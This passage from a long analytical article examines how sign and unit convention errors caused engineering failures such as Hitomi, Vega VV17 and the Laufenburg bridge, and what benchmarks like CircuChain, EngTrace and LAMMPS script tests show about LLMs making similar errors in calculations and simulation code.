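A thruster can't fire for a negative time, but the software didn't stop or raise an alarm. Its next step subtracted the smallest of the four times from all of them, which normally saves fuel because firing all four thrusters equally produces no net turn. Here the smallest time was −100, so the subtraction added 100 to each value and gave 100, 0, 100 and 0. Thrusters 1 and 3 fired, exactly as they would for a torque of +100. The same happened around the other two axes. Requests for positive torque worked properly, but requests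 for negative torque also produced positive torque. An attempt to brake a satellite already turning in the positive direction would therefore make it spin faster.

The operator had used both programs before but had never done this job, and didn't know that the signs had to change. The programs were tools for the experts who had developed them, so they had no manual and nobody had trained the operators to use them for this purpose. An engineer who asked an LLM to write a script connecting the two programs would face the same difficulty, because no document contained the rule. A very simple automated check would have caught this error, though, because all the coefficients had to be positive and the second program could have rejected any negative one.

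A simulator run should have caught the error. An operator verbally asked a colleague to do the run but didn't explain that the thruster settings had changed and needed checking, and nobody verified the results. JAXA didn't confirm that the check had taken place before ordering the upload on 28 February.

The wrong settings then stayed on board for almost four weeks. After a turn on 26 March, the satellite's software wrongly estimated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees per hour, and its correction made the satellite actually rotate. The star tracker, a camera that works out orientation from the stars, was measuring correctly, but the software was set to ignore it whenever it differed from the software's own estimate by more than one degree. The wheels that turn the satellite eventually approached their limit, and JAXA believes that the satellite then switched to a safe mode that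 used the thrusters. The safe mode should have stopped the rotation and pointed the solar panels at the sun, but with the wrong settings it sped up the rotation until the panels broke off. JAXA calculated that this would happen at about 150 degrees per second.

JAXA concluded that engineers should normally use settings verified before launch, and should send new ones to a spacecraft only after testing them on a simulator or something comparable. It also required independent verification of software and decided that one person should no longer be both project manager and lead scientist.

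The upper stage of a European Vega rocket failed on flight VV17 in November 2020 because of reversed wiring. The stage steers by swivelling its engine nozzle with electric actuators. Someone had routed and connected the actuators' control cables the wrong way round, which inverted the steering commands. The mistake had the same effect as a reversed sign in a calculation. The choice of which cable carries which command is arbitrary, so the assembly instructions have to specify it.

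The first three stages worked normally, and the upper stage ignited 483 seconds after lift-off. An Arianespace manager said at a press conference that the steering reached its limit within 10 seconds (SpaceNews, 2020). This is what one would expect from reversed feedback. The stage tumbled and fell back over the Arctic, carrying a Spanish and a French satellite.

The European Space Agency's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020) traces the inversion to a misleading assembly procedure. Several checks and tests between the assembly of the stage and the final acceptance of the rocket failed to reveal the inversion. The agency blames inconsistencies between the requirements and the required checks, but doesn't list the checks. Giulio Ranzo, the head of the manufacturer, Avio, suggested that earlier rockets had flown safely with the same kind of paperwork because experienced workers may have known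 what the procedure was supposed to mean and filled the gaps themselves. The commission recommended extra inspections and tests on the next two rockets, then permanent changes to manufacturing, assembly and acceptance.

At Laufenburg, a town divided by the Rhine between Germany and Switzerland, the builders of a new bridge discovered before finishing it that its two sides differed in height by 54 cm. Germany measures heights from the level of the North Sea and Switzerland from that of the Mediterranean, and the two zeros differ by 27 cm. The planners allowed for this difference but applied the correction in the wrong direction, which doubled it. *Laufenburg, eine geteilte Stadt, die zusammengehört* (2016), an article in Schweizer Gemeinde, a magazine for Swiss municipalities, says that someone "presumably" turned a plus into a minus, so this explanation is less certain than an accident board's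 finding.

The site managers discovered the difference in the last routine check before Christmas 2003, after workers had poured two sections of concrete. A survey of both banks from a single fixed point before pouring began would have caught it. The bridge opened on 18 December 2004, and its roadway still rises slightly towards the middle. The magazine mentions no inquiry or recommendations. The case shows that knowing the exact size of a difference between conventions isn't enough to prevent an error.

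### Warnings, reviews and tests

The five cases differ in how much warning people had and in what kind of test would have caught the error. The last column of the table is an inference from how each error arose.

| Case | Warning before the loss or discovery | Test that would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Months of disagreement in the navigation data | Put a known thruster firing through the ground software and compare the result with the specification |
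| Hitomi | None from the thruster settings | Simulate requests for both positive and negative torque |
| Vega VV17 | None reported | Command each actuator separately on the finished stage and watch which way the nozzle moves |
| Air Canada 143 | Blank gauges, which showed that a check was missing but not that the load was wrong | Measure the fuel by a method that doesn't use the same conversion factor |
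| Laufenburg | None reported before the routine check | Survey both banks from one fixed point |

None of the five errors produced a warning, a crash or a value that struck anyone as implausible when it was introduced. Mars Climate Orbiter was the only case in which the consequences later became visible with time to act, since its navigators had months and Vega's operators had only seconds. An organisation that relies on noticing strange behaviour in use therefore depends partly on how fast the system reacts. It also has to take that behaviour seriously, which was harder on Mars Climate Orbiter because of earlier formatting errors in the file. Those errors delayed the navigators' use of the data, and the board counted them among the reasons the team didn't find the unit error quickly.

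The number of reviews is a poor measure of how well a project was protected. JAXA lists six technical reviews of Hitomi between 2008 and 2014 and 21 design meetings between 2008 and 2015. About 20 meetings on operations followed in the six months before launch, or more than 60 including those on individual subsystems. None of these reviews or meetings could have found the wrong signs, because the operator didn't type them in until after launch. Participants could have arranged a procedure for changing the settings, but nobody raised the subject. On Mars Climate Orbiter, the navigators who later used the thruster data file were the people most likely to ask about its units. They hadn't attended the preliminary or critical design review, where they might have learned how often the thrusters would fire.

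An end-to-end test would probably have caught all five errors, but only if it exercised the part that was wrong. A test of Hitomi's thrusters that commanded only positive torque would have passed, because those commands worked. If Vega's two cables had simply been swapped, sending the same command to both actuators at once would have looked normal. A test of the Mars Climate Orbiter software that checked only that the navigation program could open the file would have passed with values in pound-force seconds. Someone has to work out the expected result beforehand from the specification, including its direction and unit. Some safety standards require such a test of polarity.

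In most of these cases the problem was also simpler than a shared blind spot. The previous section's formula assumes that both checks take place. On Hitomi, the simulator run that would have been the second check never happened, and on Mars Climate Orbiter the end-to-end test apparently didn't either. A skipped check has no chance of finding an error, however independent it looks in the plan. On Vega, by contrast, staff performed the prescribed checks and all of them missed the inversion, so performing the same checks more carefully might not have saved the rocket. Air Canada's calculation comes closest to a shared blind spot, since anyone who accepted the conversion factor would have confirmed the wrong load.

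### How far five cases can take the argument

The inverted cables were enough to cause the loss of Vega, but some of the other losses also depended on other faults. On flight 143, the crew would probably have noticed the shortage if the gauges had worked. Hitomi was lost because of both the false estimate of its rotation and the wrong thruster settings. Its safe mode might well have rescued it if the signs had been right, so the convention error mattered because it disabled the system meant to deal with other faults.

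The error an inquiry names as the cause also depends on its definitions. NASA's rules at the time defined a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain that the organisation could have systematically controlled. The board therefore named one root cause, the failure to use metric units, and listed eight other problems, such as poor communication and inadequate training, as contributing causes. In a statement carried in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA instead blamed the checks and balances that should have detected the error, saying "The problem here was not the error". JAXA took a similar view of Hitomi, reasoning that organisations can't reduce human error to zero and should design their procedures to allow for it. These accounts agree on the facts but differ on which failure to treat as the cause, so someone counting "accidents caused by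 unit errors" would get different totals depending on which account they followed.

These cases can't show how common convention errors are. Investigators study accidents that are expensive, public or frightening, which is why three of the five are space missions. Nobody investigates a reversed sign that an engineer quickly corrects, or an error that slightly weakens a structure that never carries its full load. To work out a rate, we would need to know how many calculations engineers made and how many contained convention errors, and accident reports provide neither number. The Mars Climate Orbiter board noted that spacecraft projects make mistakes and usually have processes that catch them. The accidents show that convention errors can cause accidents even in serious organisations, but not that they often do. They also can't show whether LLMs would make such errors more or less often than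 the people involved.

Knowing that the factor was 4.45 also makes the navigators' discrepancies look like a more obvious clue than they were at the time. The discrepancies were slight and barely measurable, and the small team that saw them was responsible for three missions. Comparing the tracking data with the spacecraft's own calculations may seem more obvious now than it was to people who didn't know that those calculations existed.

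But some of the missed checks didn't require hindsight, because they were already part of the rules or the day's work. The interface specification for Mars Climate Orbiter required newton-seconds before anyone wrote the file. Air Canada's equipment list ruled out departure with blank gauges, and a Hitomi operator had asked for the simulator run. People skipped these checks, misunderstood them or believed they could work around them. Criticism of those omissions is easier to justify than criticism of people for failing to think of a test that nobody had proposed.

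## Tests of AI on engineering calculations

Benchmarks can give an error rate, unlike accident reports, because their designers know how many problems a model attempted and what the correct answers were. CircuChain (Ravishankara, February 2026) is the most direct test of whether LLMs follow a declared convention. By its count, GPT-5 broke the convention in 34 of 100 answers. Several tests that measured something else also recorded sign and unit errors, and the strongest recent models they covered seem to make few of them.

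### How CircuChain works

CircuChain contains 50 direct-current circuits, ten of each of these types:

- a supermesh, with three loops and a shared source
- a T-network, with two loops that have a middle branch in common and a source on each side
- a Wheatstone bridge, with four resistors in a diamond and a connection across the middle
- a ladder, in which the same pattern of components repeats in stages
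- a circuit with a dependent source, whose voltage follows the voltage somewhere else in the circuit.

Each model solves every circuit once with Kirchhoff's voltage law and once with the current law, which makes 100 tasks. A task typically requires three mesh currents and two voltages, and the answer passes only if every value is close to the correct one.

The prompts all state the same conventions: mesh currents run clockwise unless the problem states otherwise, voltages are relative to the declared ground, and the passive sign convention applies. The meaning of a minus sign should therefore be unambiguous.

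As an illustration (not one of the benchmark's own circuits), suppose that a T-network has a 12 V source on each side, both with the positive terminal at the top, and 2 Ω in each of its three branches. With both mesh currents clockwise, the equations are

4I₁ − 2I₂ = 12
−2I₁ + 4I₂ = −12

and the solution is I₁ = +2 A and I₂ = −2 A. Each source supplies 2 A, but the right-hand source drives its current anticlockwise. A model that answers +2 A for both currents has understood the circuit but broken the declared convention.

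About half of the circuits are traps, Ravishankara's term for circuits whose correct answer looks unusual in this way. Some traps have the stronger source on the side where a textbook reader wouldn't expect it. Others have very unequal resistances or a dependent source with a strong effect on the voltage that controls it. The rest of the circuits are controls, which behave in the ordinary way.

A program compares each answer with the values on which the two solvers agreed. GPT-5 then gives each wrong answer exactly one label, based on the problem, the tested model's working and the correct values. It is instructed not to solve the circuit itself. A wrong sign on a correct magnitude or the use of the wrong law counts as a compliance error. Wrong equations, wrong arithmetic, and invented or unfinished work count as competence errors.

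The judge checks only wrong answers, so a model that used the wrong law but got the right values would presumably pass. The paper doesn't report sign errors and method violations separately, but most of the compliance errors were probably wrong signs, because using the wrong law doesn't by itself change the values.

| Model | Correct | Compliance errors | Competence errors | Compliance errors as a share of answers without a competence error |
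|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 34 | 0 | 34 of 100 (34%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65 | 7 | 28 | 7 of 72 (10%) |
| o4-mini | 57 | 31 | 12 | 31 of 88 (35%) |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 89 | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 1 | 96 | 1 of 4 (25%) |

The last column is recalculated from Ravishankara's figures. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are too close to rank on accuracy, because with 100 tasks each score is uncertain by about nine points either way. But they fail in very different ways.

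### Do stronger models follow conventions less well?

Ravishankara reports that GPT-5 made no competence errors but the most compliance errors, while the two weakest models made one compliance error each. The paper calls this a trade-off between compliance and competence.

The single label may understate how often weak models make convention errors. If GPT-4o sets up the wrong equations and also reverses an arrow, the judge records a competence error but no compliance error. GPT-4o failed on competence in 89 tasks, so the judge could record a compliance error in only the other 11. GPT-4o may have made convention errors in anywhere from 1 to 90 tasks.

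The comparison is fairer without the competence errors, as in the last column of the table, and the trade-off then mostly disappears. GPT-5 and o4-mini broke conventions about equally often, even though GPT-5 got nine more tasks right. Opus 4.5 was as accurate as GPT-5 but broke conventions less than a third as often. The figures for the two weakest models are nearly useless, since 1 error in 11 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 41%. GPT-5 and o4-mini both come from OpenAI, so the difference between them and Opus 4.5 could have more to do with how a company trains its models than with how capable they are, but three models are too few to tell.

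This comparison is imperfect too, because it drops 28 of Opus 4.5's tasks, which may have been the ones where a convention was hardest to follow. If Opus 4.5 had also broken the convention in all 28, its total would be 35, about the same as GPT-5's.

The labels are also uncertain, partly because GPT-5 labeled its own failures. To check them, Ravishankara had Claude 3.5 Sonnet relabel a random 50 failures. The two models' labels agreed on compliance or competence in 80% of cases. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for that distinction and 0.53 for the five detailed labels. The five models failed 299 tasks in total, so a random 50 would include only about six of GPT-5's. If a fifth of GPT-5's labels were wrong, it would still have about 27 compliance errors. GPT-5's high rate of compliance errors is therefore more believable than its having made no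 competence errors.

### Traps, habits and wording

CircuChain declares ordinary textbook conventions, so a model would probably use clockwise loops and the passive sign convention even if the prompt didn't mention them. The traps mostly change component values and source directions, while the convention stays the same. Ravishankara acknowledges this and suggests that later versions reverse polarities explicitly or move the reference node.

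GPT-5's errors on the control tasks are harder to explain by habit, because the usual convention and the declared one agree. All of GPT-5's failures count as compliance errors, so its compliance error rates can be calculated directly from its accuracy. It broke the rules in 16 of 52 control tasks (31%) and 18 of 48 trap tasks (38%). With samples this small, the seven-point gap could easily be chance. Opus 4.5 did better on the traps (69% correct) than on the controls (62%). The paper sometimes describes the traps and controls as matched pairs, but 52 and 48 tasks can't all be paired, so one group may be harder.

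Occasional dropped minus signs don't explain the results well either, because they should be more common in longer calculations. GPT-5 solved all 20 ladder tasks, which need several linked equations, but failed 14 of 20 tasks on the T-network, which has only two loops. It also failed 10 bridge tasks, 7 dependent-source tasks and 3 supermesh tasks. The other strong models also failed many of the T-network tasks, 10 for Opus 4.5 and 16 for o4-mini.

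When three good models get such a simple circuit wrong, the wording may be ambiguous. If the problem in the illustration above had asked for "the current in the right-hand loop", an engineer might reasonably answer 2 A, meaning the current that the right-hand source supplies, while the answer key would have −2 A. The label would be the same whether the model had misread the question or the question was unclear.

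Both solvers start from component values and source directions that Ravishankara had already fixed. Their agreement therefore checks the answer key's arithmetic, but not whether a reader would get the same circuit and source directions from the text. Having several engineers solve the T-network problems from the text alone would be a better test. If they also disagreed about the signs, GPT-5's 34% would partly reflect the quality of the questions.

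### What experts found in newer models' mistakes

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) tested the questions in *ENGTRACE* on people. EngTrace has 150 templates covering chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that picks realistic values, writes a question, and calculates the answer and every intermediate value.

Three experts in each branch solved one version of every template by hand before seeing the official solution. Of the 504 results they could compare, 459 matched within 1%. In the first round, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates that a panel of three LLMs had passed. Gull and colleagues then revised the templates until all three experts in the branch approved every one. The team had also hidden four faulty templates in each branch's set, including one with a reversed sign and one with a wrong unit conversion.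 In the civil engineering set, one formula added water pressure to the stress in soil instead of subtracting it. Every expert rejected all four faulty templates in their set.

In the October 2026 version of the study, eleven LLMs each answered 15 versions of every template without tools, for a total of 24,750 answers. The best model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 98.8% of the available credit, and the weakest, gpt-oss-20b, scored 80.8%.

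To find out what went wrong, three experts each read 137 wrong answers from four of the models. They chose the most fundamental error in each answer, which gives 411 readings:

| Most fundamental error | Readings |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 261 |
| Formula or principle | 73 |
| Set-up or assumption | 37 |
| No error | 21 |
| Sign or direction | 11 |
| Hallucination | 7 |
| Unit | 1 |

A majority of the experts blamed a sign error in only 4 of the 137 answers, and a unit error in none. Two of the four were among the 39 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 mini that the experts read. That model missed about 15% of the available credit at the settings used for these answers, so if the 39 are typical, a sign error was the main fault in fewer than one in a hundred of its answers. A sign error could still go unrecorded if the same answer also had a wrong formula, as in CircuChain, but not because of a calculation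 slip, since the experts ranked sign errors above calculation errors.

EngTrace's method of accepting answers is a bigger reason for caution. It allows for certain unit factors, since 2.5 m and 2,500 mm are the same length, but the published rule compares only the numbers, so "2,500 m" could apparently pass as well. An "absolute-value clause" also appears from its name to ignore the sign of some answers. This can be sensible if a question asks how far a beam bends, where −5 mm and 5 mm may both be fine, but it could also let a real convention error through.

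When Gull and colleagues rescored the answers without the clause, 310 lost some or all of their credit. That is just over 1% of all answers, but it is many compared with the number of mistakes. For GLM-5.3-Flash, 76 accepted answers depended on the clause, while the study lists only 12 readable wrong answers, excluding a few problems that have no intermediate values. The experts who classified errors read only answers that the check had marked wrong, so their work doesn't show how many of the 310 had a misleading sign. Sign errors might therefore be more common than the 11 readings suggest.

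Many of the points the best models lost had nothing to do with engineering. The five highest-scoring models lost 231 points over 11,250 answers. Of these, 71 were for missing or unreadable answers, and 38 were for values within 0.2% of the correct one that didn't have exactly the digits the question prescribed. A required number of digits is also a declared convention, but breaking it is rarely dangerous. A benchmark that reports "failure to follow instructions" as one number would combine these cases with errors such as reversed currents.

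EngTrace also shows why a correct number isn't enough if someone wants to reuse the method. Gull and colleagues took 60 sound solutions and changed a stated rule in each without changing any digits. In one, the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is its cross-sectional area A divided by its wetted perimeter P, became P/A. The arithmetic below it was still 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m, but an engineer who applied the formula as written would get about 1.16. The automatic numerical checks caught none of the 60 changes, and the best of four LLM judges caught 22.

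### Sign slips in matrix calculations

Matrix problems need no declared convention, so they can show how often models get a sign wrong when it depends only on the mathematics. *LinAlg-Bench* tested ten LLMs, without tools, on 660 such problems. Of the 6,600 answers, 1,156 were wrong, and in 270 of those the first mistake was a wrong sign on the right magnitude. These sign errors occurred in nine kinds of task, from multiplying matrices to finding determinants (single numbers calculated from all the entries of a square matrix).

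Stronger models made fewer sign errors, the opposite of the trend in CircuChain. The four models with the worst results on large determinants (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) made 221 of the 270 sign errors, about one for every 12 answers they gave. Gemini 3.1 Pro made none, and the other five models made 49, about one for every 67 answers.

Here too, each answer gets only one label, which affects the trend in sign errors. Sign errors caused 33% of failures on 3 × 3 matrices but only 17% on 5 × 5 matrices. The share fell because the models more often invented an answer to the larger problems instead of working it out, not because they had become better at signs. An invented answer has no working where a sign error could occur. Counting sign errors as a share of failures would therefore make the larger problems look safer.

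A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, traces one such error in Qwen2.5 72B. The model was calculating a 4 × 4 determinant by adding up four terms, with alternating plus and minus signs in front of them. It wrote a minus before the third term where the rule requires a plus. Every later step was correct, but the wrong sign changed the term from −120 to +120, so the sum was 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323 instead of 83.

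The researchers collected more errors like this from five open models, using determinants and integration by parts, a calculus method. On determinants, Gemma 3 27B made sign errors in 266 of 4,050 problems (7%) and Qwen2.5 72B in 233 of 675 (35%). Across both tasks, models wrote a minus sign in error 1,037 times and a plus sign in error 491 times, although Gemma more often made the opposite error. The paper suggests that models may learn to favor minus signs because written mathematics marks negative results with a sign and usually leaves positive ones bare. The researchers found part of this tendency in Qwen's network before the developer had trained it to follow instructions.

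Models do seem to have sign biases, but a bias towards minus is different from a preference for one convention, because it would produce a wrong answer whichever directions were chosen as positive. It is also hard to remove. When the researchers weakened the signal for minus inside Llama 3.3 70B, they reversed 35% of its wrong minus signs in determinants, but also 95% of its correct ones.

### Older models and their assumptions

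Sign errors were already a small share of the mistakes made by older models. In *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems* (Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues, 2025), experts marked the work of five LLMs released between 2022 and 2024 as they would mark students' work. Each model attempted each problem three times, and the experts gave a reason for every half-point they took off.

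Inconsistent signs, such as heat flowing in the wrong direction, accounted for 25 of the 402 half-points lost on 13 simple problems and 1 of the 1,192 lost on nine harder ones. GPT-3.5 did so badly on the harder set that the researchers left it out. Almost 80% of the losses on the harder problems came from wrong assumptions or losing track of the situation. When several reasons applied, the experts chose the dominant one, so a model that had misunderstood the whole process would rarely lose marks for a sign. The drop from 25 to 1 therefore doesn't mean that the models handled signs better on harder problems.

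One of the simple problems gives better evidence of habit than any of the sign counts. It describes a process with no heat exchange but doesn't say whether the process is reversible (able to run backwards without loss). Textbook examples often assume reversibility, but this problem doesn't allow that assumption. All five models made it in all three attempts. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that Loubet and colleagues tried separately, scored 0.5, 4.5 and 3 out of 4.5 on the same problem.

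GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 occasionally replaced the fluid properties given in the problem with values from an unknown source. An engineer who specified a design basis might not notice the change, because the result could look normal. These models are now old, and the study doesn't show whether current ones do the same.

### Why the results differ

Newer and stronger models probably drop fewer signs during a calculation. The matrix results suggest this, and EngTrace's experts found few sign errors in models from 2026. But this doesn't explain the CircuChain results, where GPT-5 was the most accurate model and had the most compliance errors. GPT-5 isn't among EngTrace's eleven models, so the two benchmarks can't show whether its successors improved or whether the tests measured different things.

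Differences in scoring explain part of the gap. A CircuChain answer typically has five signed values, and one wrong sign fails the whole task. If each sign were wrong 8% of the time, independently of the others, 34% of tasks would fail. The signs aren't independent, because one reversed arrow can affect several values, but the error rate per task will generally be higher than the error rate per value. EngTrace often requires just one value and may sometimes ignore its sign.

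None of these studies compared a usual convention with an unusual one, so the choice of convention explains less of their results than one might expect. CircuChain used textbook conventions throughout, and the matrix problems involved no choice of convention. The low rates in EngTrace are consistent with models following their habits on textbook-style problems, but they don't show how the models would perform on a project whose specification requires depth to be positive upwards or every loop to be drawn anticlockwise.

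A direct test would give models the same circuits twice, once with clockwise and once with anticlockwise loops. Errors caused by habit should be more common in the anticlockwise version, while errors caused by ambiguous questions or ordinary slips should appear in both. Scoring would have to record magnitude and sign separately so that a physics error couldn't hide a convention error.

Such a test would also need to be much larger than CircuChain. If strong models now make sign errors in 1% of tasks under the usual convention and 3% under the unusual one, researchers would need about 770 tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 tasks of each kind, they would expect one error against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

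## Tests of AI-written simulation models and code

Convention errors can be harder to spot in a program written by an LLM than in a written-out calculation, where the engineer can see the answer with its sign and unit. In a program, the wrong number may be in one line of an input file or exist only while the program runs. Some mistakes stop the program with an error message, but with a reversed sign or a value in the wrong unit, the program often runs to the end and produces a plausible plot.

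For example, suppose a rod of length L = 1 m contains an electric heater and both ends stay at 20 °C. Its thermal conductivity is k = 1 W/(m·K), and the heater gives off q = 80 W per cubic metre. The temperature T then satisfies −kT″ = q, where T″ measures how sharply the temperature curve bends. The middle of the rod is qL²/(8k) = 10 °C warmer than the ends, or 30 °C. If the program contains q = −80 instead, it models a cooler, and the middle is at 10 °C. Both versions run without errors, use the same units and produce smooth curves. Someone looking at the plot can't tell which one is right without knowing that the rod contains a heater.

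Simulation results also often go straight into other software. A program that calculates thermal expansion would read the wrong temperatures and report that the rod gets shorter when it gets longer. The person looking at that result would see the output of this second program, not of the simulation that contains the reversed sign.

### Mixed units and frames

The 12th Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition (GTOC 12) asked teams of experts to plan an asteroid-mining campaign. Ships had to leave Earth, set up mining equipment on some of 60,000 candidate asteroids, and later collect the minerals and bring them home, all within 15 years. Teams in these competitions get about four weeks. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to an LLM agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and revises the program. None of the agent's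 attempts passed the competition's own validator.

Del Campo and colleagues read more than 600 rounds of revision by Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that inconsistent units and coordinate systems were the most critical and pervasive source of error. The programs mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds. They often combined numbers in the problem's units with numbers from software libraries that used different units, without converting either.

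Gemini also tended to misdiagnose these errors. Mission planners use a Lambert solver to find an orbit that joins two points in a given time. Suppose the solver needs kilometres but the program supplies astronomical units (AU), each about 150 million km. A planet 1 AU from the Sun then appears to be 1 km from the Sun's centre, and the solver finds no usable route. Gemini often attributed such failures to a launch window that was too narrow and widened it, which couldn't help. It rarely printed the values inside the program, which could have exposed the mismatch.

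The study doesn't count the unit errors, and its error analysis covers only this model. Other faults, such as programs that ran out of time or memory and a blank last line that crashed the validator, also contributed to the failures. For the other LLMs, an AI judge scored only the proposed strategy. The average score rose from 9.3 out of 26 for GPT-4 Turbo to 21.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the models got much better at planning the mission. But all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results can't show whether current models still mix up units this often.

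Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, tested eight LLMs, including some newer models, on LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of individual atoms. They asked each model to write input scripts for three tasks, ten times each. A program checked the grammar of each script and then ran it for ten time steps. The last stage compared the simulation's temperatures, dimensions, speeds and other settings with those requested.

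| Task | Scripts | Passed the grammar check | Ran | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an aluminium crystal at 300 K | 80 | 76 | 67 | 58 |
| Heat a nickel crystal from 300 K to 2,500 K | 80 | 69 | 57 | 23 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target | 80 | 48 | 13 | 1 |

Some of the scripts counted in the "Ran" column ran only after the researchers replaced the forces between the atoms with a dummy setting. Experts checked the final column by hand for the five older models, but the results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from an automated check that experts haven't yet confirmed. The one correct projectile script came from GPT-5. Nine of the 30 projectile scripts from the three newest models ran, but none was fully correct.

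Many of the failures had nothing to do with units. The most common fault was choosing the wrong format for the data on forces between atoms, which the prompts hadn't specified. But the projectile task also produced a clear unit error. The prompt gave the speed as 2 km/s, and the scripts used a setting under which LAMMPS measures length in ångströms (Å) and time in picoseconds (ps). The conversion is

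1 Å/ps = 10⁻¹⁰ m ÷ 10⁻¹² s = 100 m/s
2 km/s = 2,000 m/s = 20 Å/ps

so the script should contain 20. Holbrook and colleagues found that models frequently wrote 2000, apparently assuming metres per second. LAMMPS reads this as 200,000 m/s, or 200 km/s. The projectile is then a hundred times too fast and has 10,000 times too much kinetic energy.

A short test run has limited value here because it ends long before the collision that the simulation is supposed to study. If the time step is a typical 0.001 ps, a projectile at the correct speed moves 0.2 Å in ten steps, but the gap between projectile and target is 1.5 nm, or 15 Å.

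Holbrook and colleagues then gave two models the automated checks as a tool they could use while writing. Each model wrote one script per task, and five of the six scripts were fully correct, including one for the projectile. The sixth, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed every automated stage even though its simulated system was 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times too large in volume. The script multiplied one time too many by the crystal's spacing, which is about 3.3 Å in niobium, so this looks like a confusion between lengths in ångströms and lengths in crystal cells. An expert found the error by reviewing the script. Six scripts are too few to show how much the tool helps.

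### Models that run but describe a different system

Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, measured how often such errors occur in simulations of machines. In their benchmark, MecEng, an LLM must turn a description of a machine, such as a pendulum or a wheeled vehicle, into a simulation. A program then compares the result with a correct simulation written by an expert. There were 50 kinds of task with rigid parts, and each LLM received 20 versions of each, with different dimensions and other values, for a total of 1,000 tasks.

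For the eight best open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), the simulation ran to the end in an average of 90.1% of tasks but passed every check in only 73.0%. Gerstmayr and colleagues describe the 17.1% that ran but failed at least one check as executable models with physical or kinematic errors that are hard to detect.

That figure is probably a little too high, because an LLM could write a correct simulation and still fail a check by choosing the wrong software components from a list in an earlier step. Qwen3.5 122B, for example, matched the structure and settings of the expert's model in 74.1% of tasks but passed every check in only 62.5%. The simulated motion matched the expert's in 77.5% of tasks on average, so by this measure the simulation ran but moved wrongly in 12.6% of tasks. That share was 7.4% for GPT-5.2 and 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

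Gerstmayr and colleagues sorted the errors into groups such as positions, starting velocities, masses and joints. They didn't count reversed signs or wrong reference points separately, so the share of convention errors is unknown, but one of their examples clearly involves a reference level. The LLM has to stand a table on the ground, and the table's description puts the origin of its coordinates at the centre of the tabletop. If the legs are 700 mm high and the top is 40 mm thick, the origin belongs at 700 + 20 = 720 mm. Many models raised the table by the height of the legs alone, which with these dimensions would put its feet 20 mm below the floor. The simulation can still run, and the mistake would be easy to overlook in a picture of the whole table.

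A test of heating and ventilation models shows how much a failure rate can depend on what the prompt leaves unspecified. *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs on plain-language descriptions of 14 systems. Each LLM wrote a list of the equipment, connections and sizes, and other software turned the list into a simulation. A trial passed if the temperature, dew point and air flow at certain points agreed with a hidden reference model within a tolerance. To set the tolerance, the researchers changed each size in the reference model by 20% and recorded how far the results moved. After a failure, the LLM received the error message and could retry up to three times.

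With five repetitions there were 560 trials, of which 372 passed (66.4%). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 98.6% of its trials and the small model Qwen3.5 9B passed 7.1%, so the average depends heavily on which models took part. Joo and colleagues classified the other 188 trials by the main fault in the best attempt:

| Fault | Trials |
|---|---|
| Ran, but settled into a different state from the reference model | 93 |
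| Invalid names, values or format | 50 |
| Broke the software's convention for air that recirculates | 27 |
| Sizing or numerical failure before reaching a steady state | 8 |
| Wrong unit | 1 |
| Other | 9 |

The 27 failures in the third row concern a convention of the software, not of ventilation engineering. When air returns to an earlier point in the system, the specification must declare the loop and give the initial state of the returning air. The LLMs left this out or wrote it in another form. Such a mistake wastes time, but it's less dangerous than a reversed sign because the software generally can't build a model without the declaration.

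Of the 93 trials that ran but settled into a different state, 39 did so because of an ambiguity in the prompt about heater size. These systems dry air with a rotor, a turning wheel that takes up moisture, and a second stream of hot air dries the wheel. The prompt's sizing guide gave a default heater for the second stream and a much larger one for a small air flow that has to get close to the temperature of an 80 °C heating medium. Four of the descriptions could fit this exception, but only one of the four reference models used the larger heater. An LLM that chose the larger heater for any of the other three systems failed, even though the prompt allowed either.

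This explains the study's two pass rates. The rate is 372/560 = 66.4% if only agreement with the reference model counts as a pass, and 411/560 = 73.4% if the 39 ambiguous trials count too. The first measures how often the LLMs reproduced the reference model, and the second is a fairer measure of their engineering. A careful engineer would probably have asked which heater to use, but the test didn't allow questions. Some of CircuChain's failures may have a similar explanation.

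The table shows only one unit failure, which is surprising because the descriptions used field units such as °C and cubic metres per hour and left the conversion to the LLM. Joo and colleagues say that unit errors are a recurring problem in this task. The table covers only the best attempt in each trial, so it leaves out any unit error that an LLM corrected after reading the error message. One of the automated checks rejects temperatures outside 200 to 500 K, which catches a supply temperature of 16 °C written as 16 K. The correct value is 273.15 + 16 = 289.15 K. But a program that subtracted 16 instead of adding it would get 257.15 K, or −16 °C, which the check would accept.

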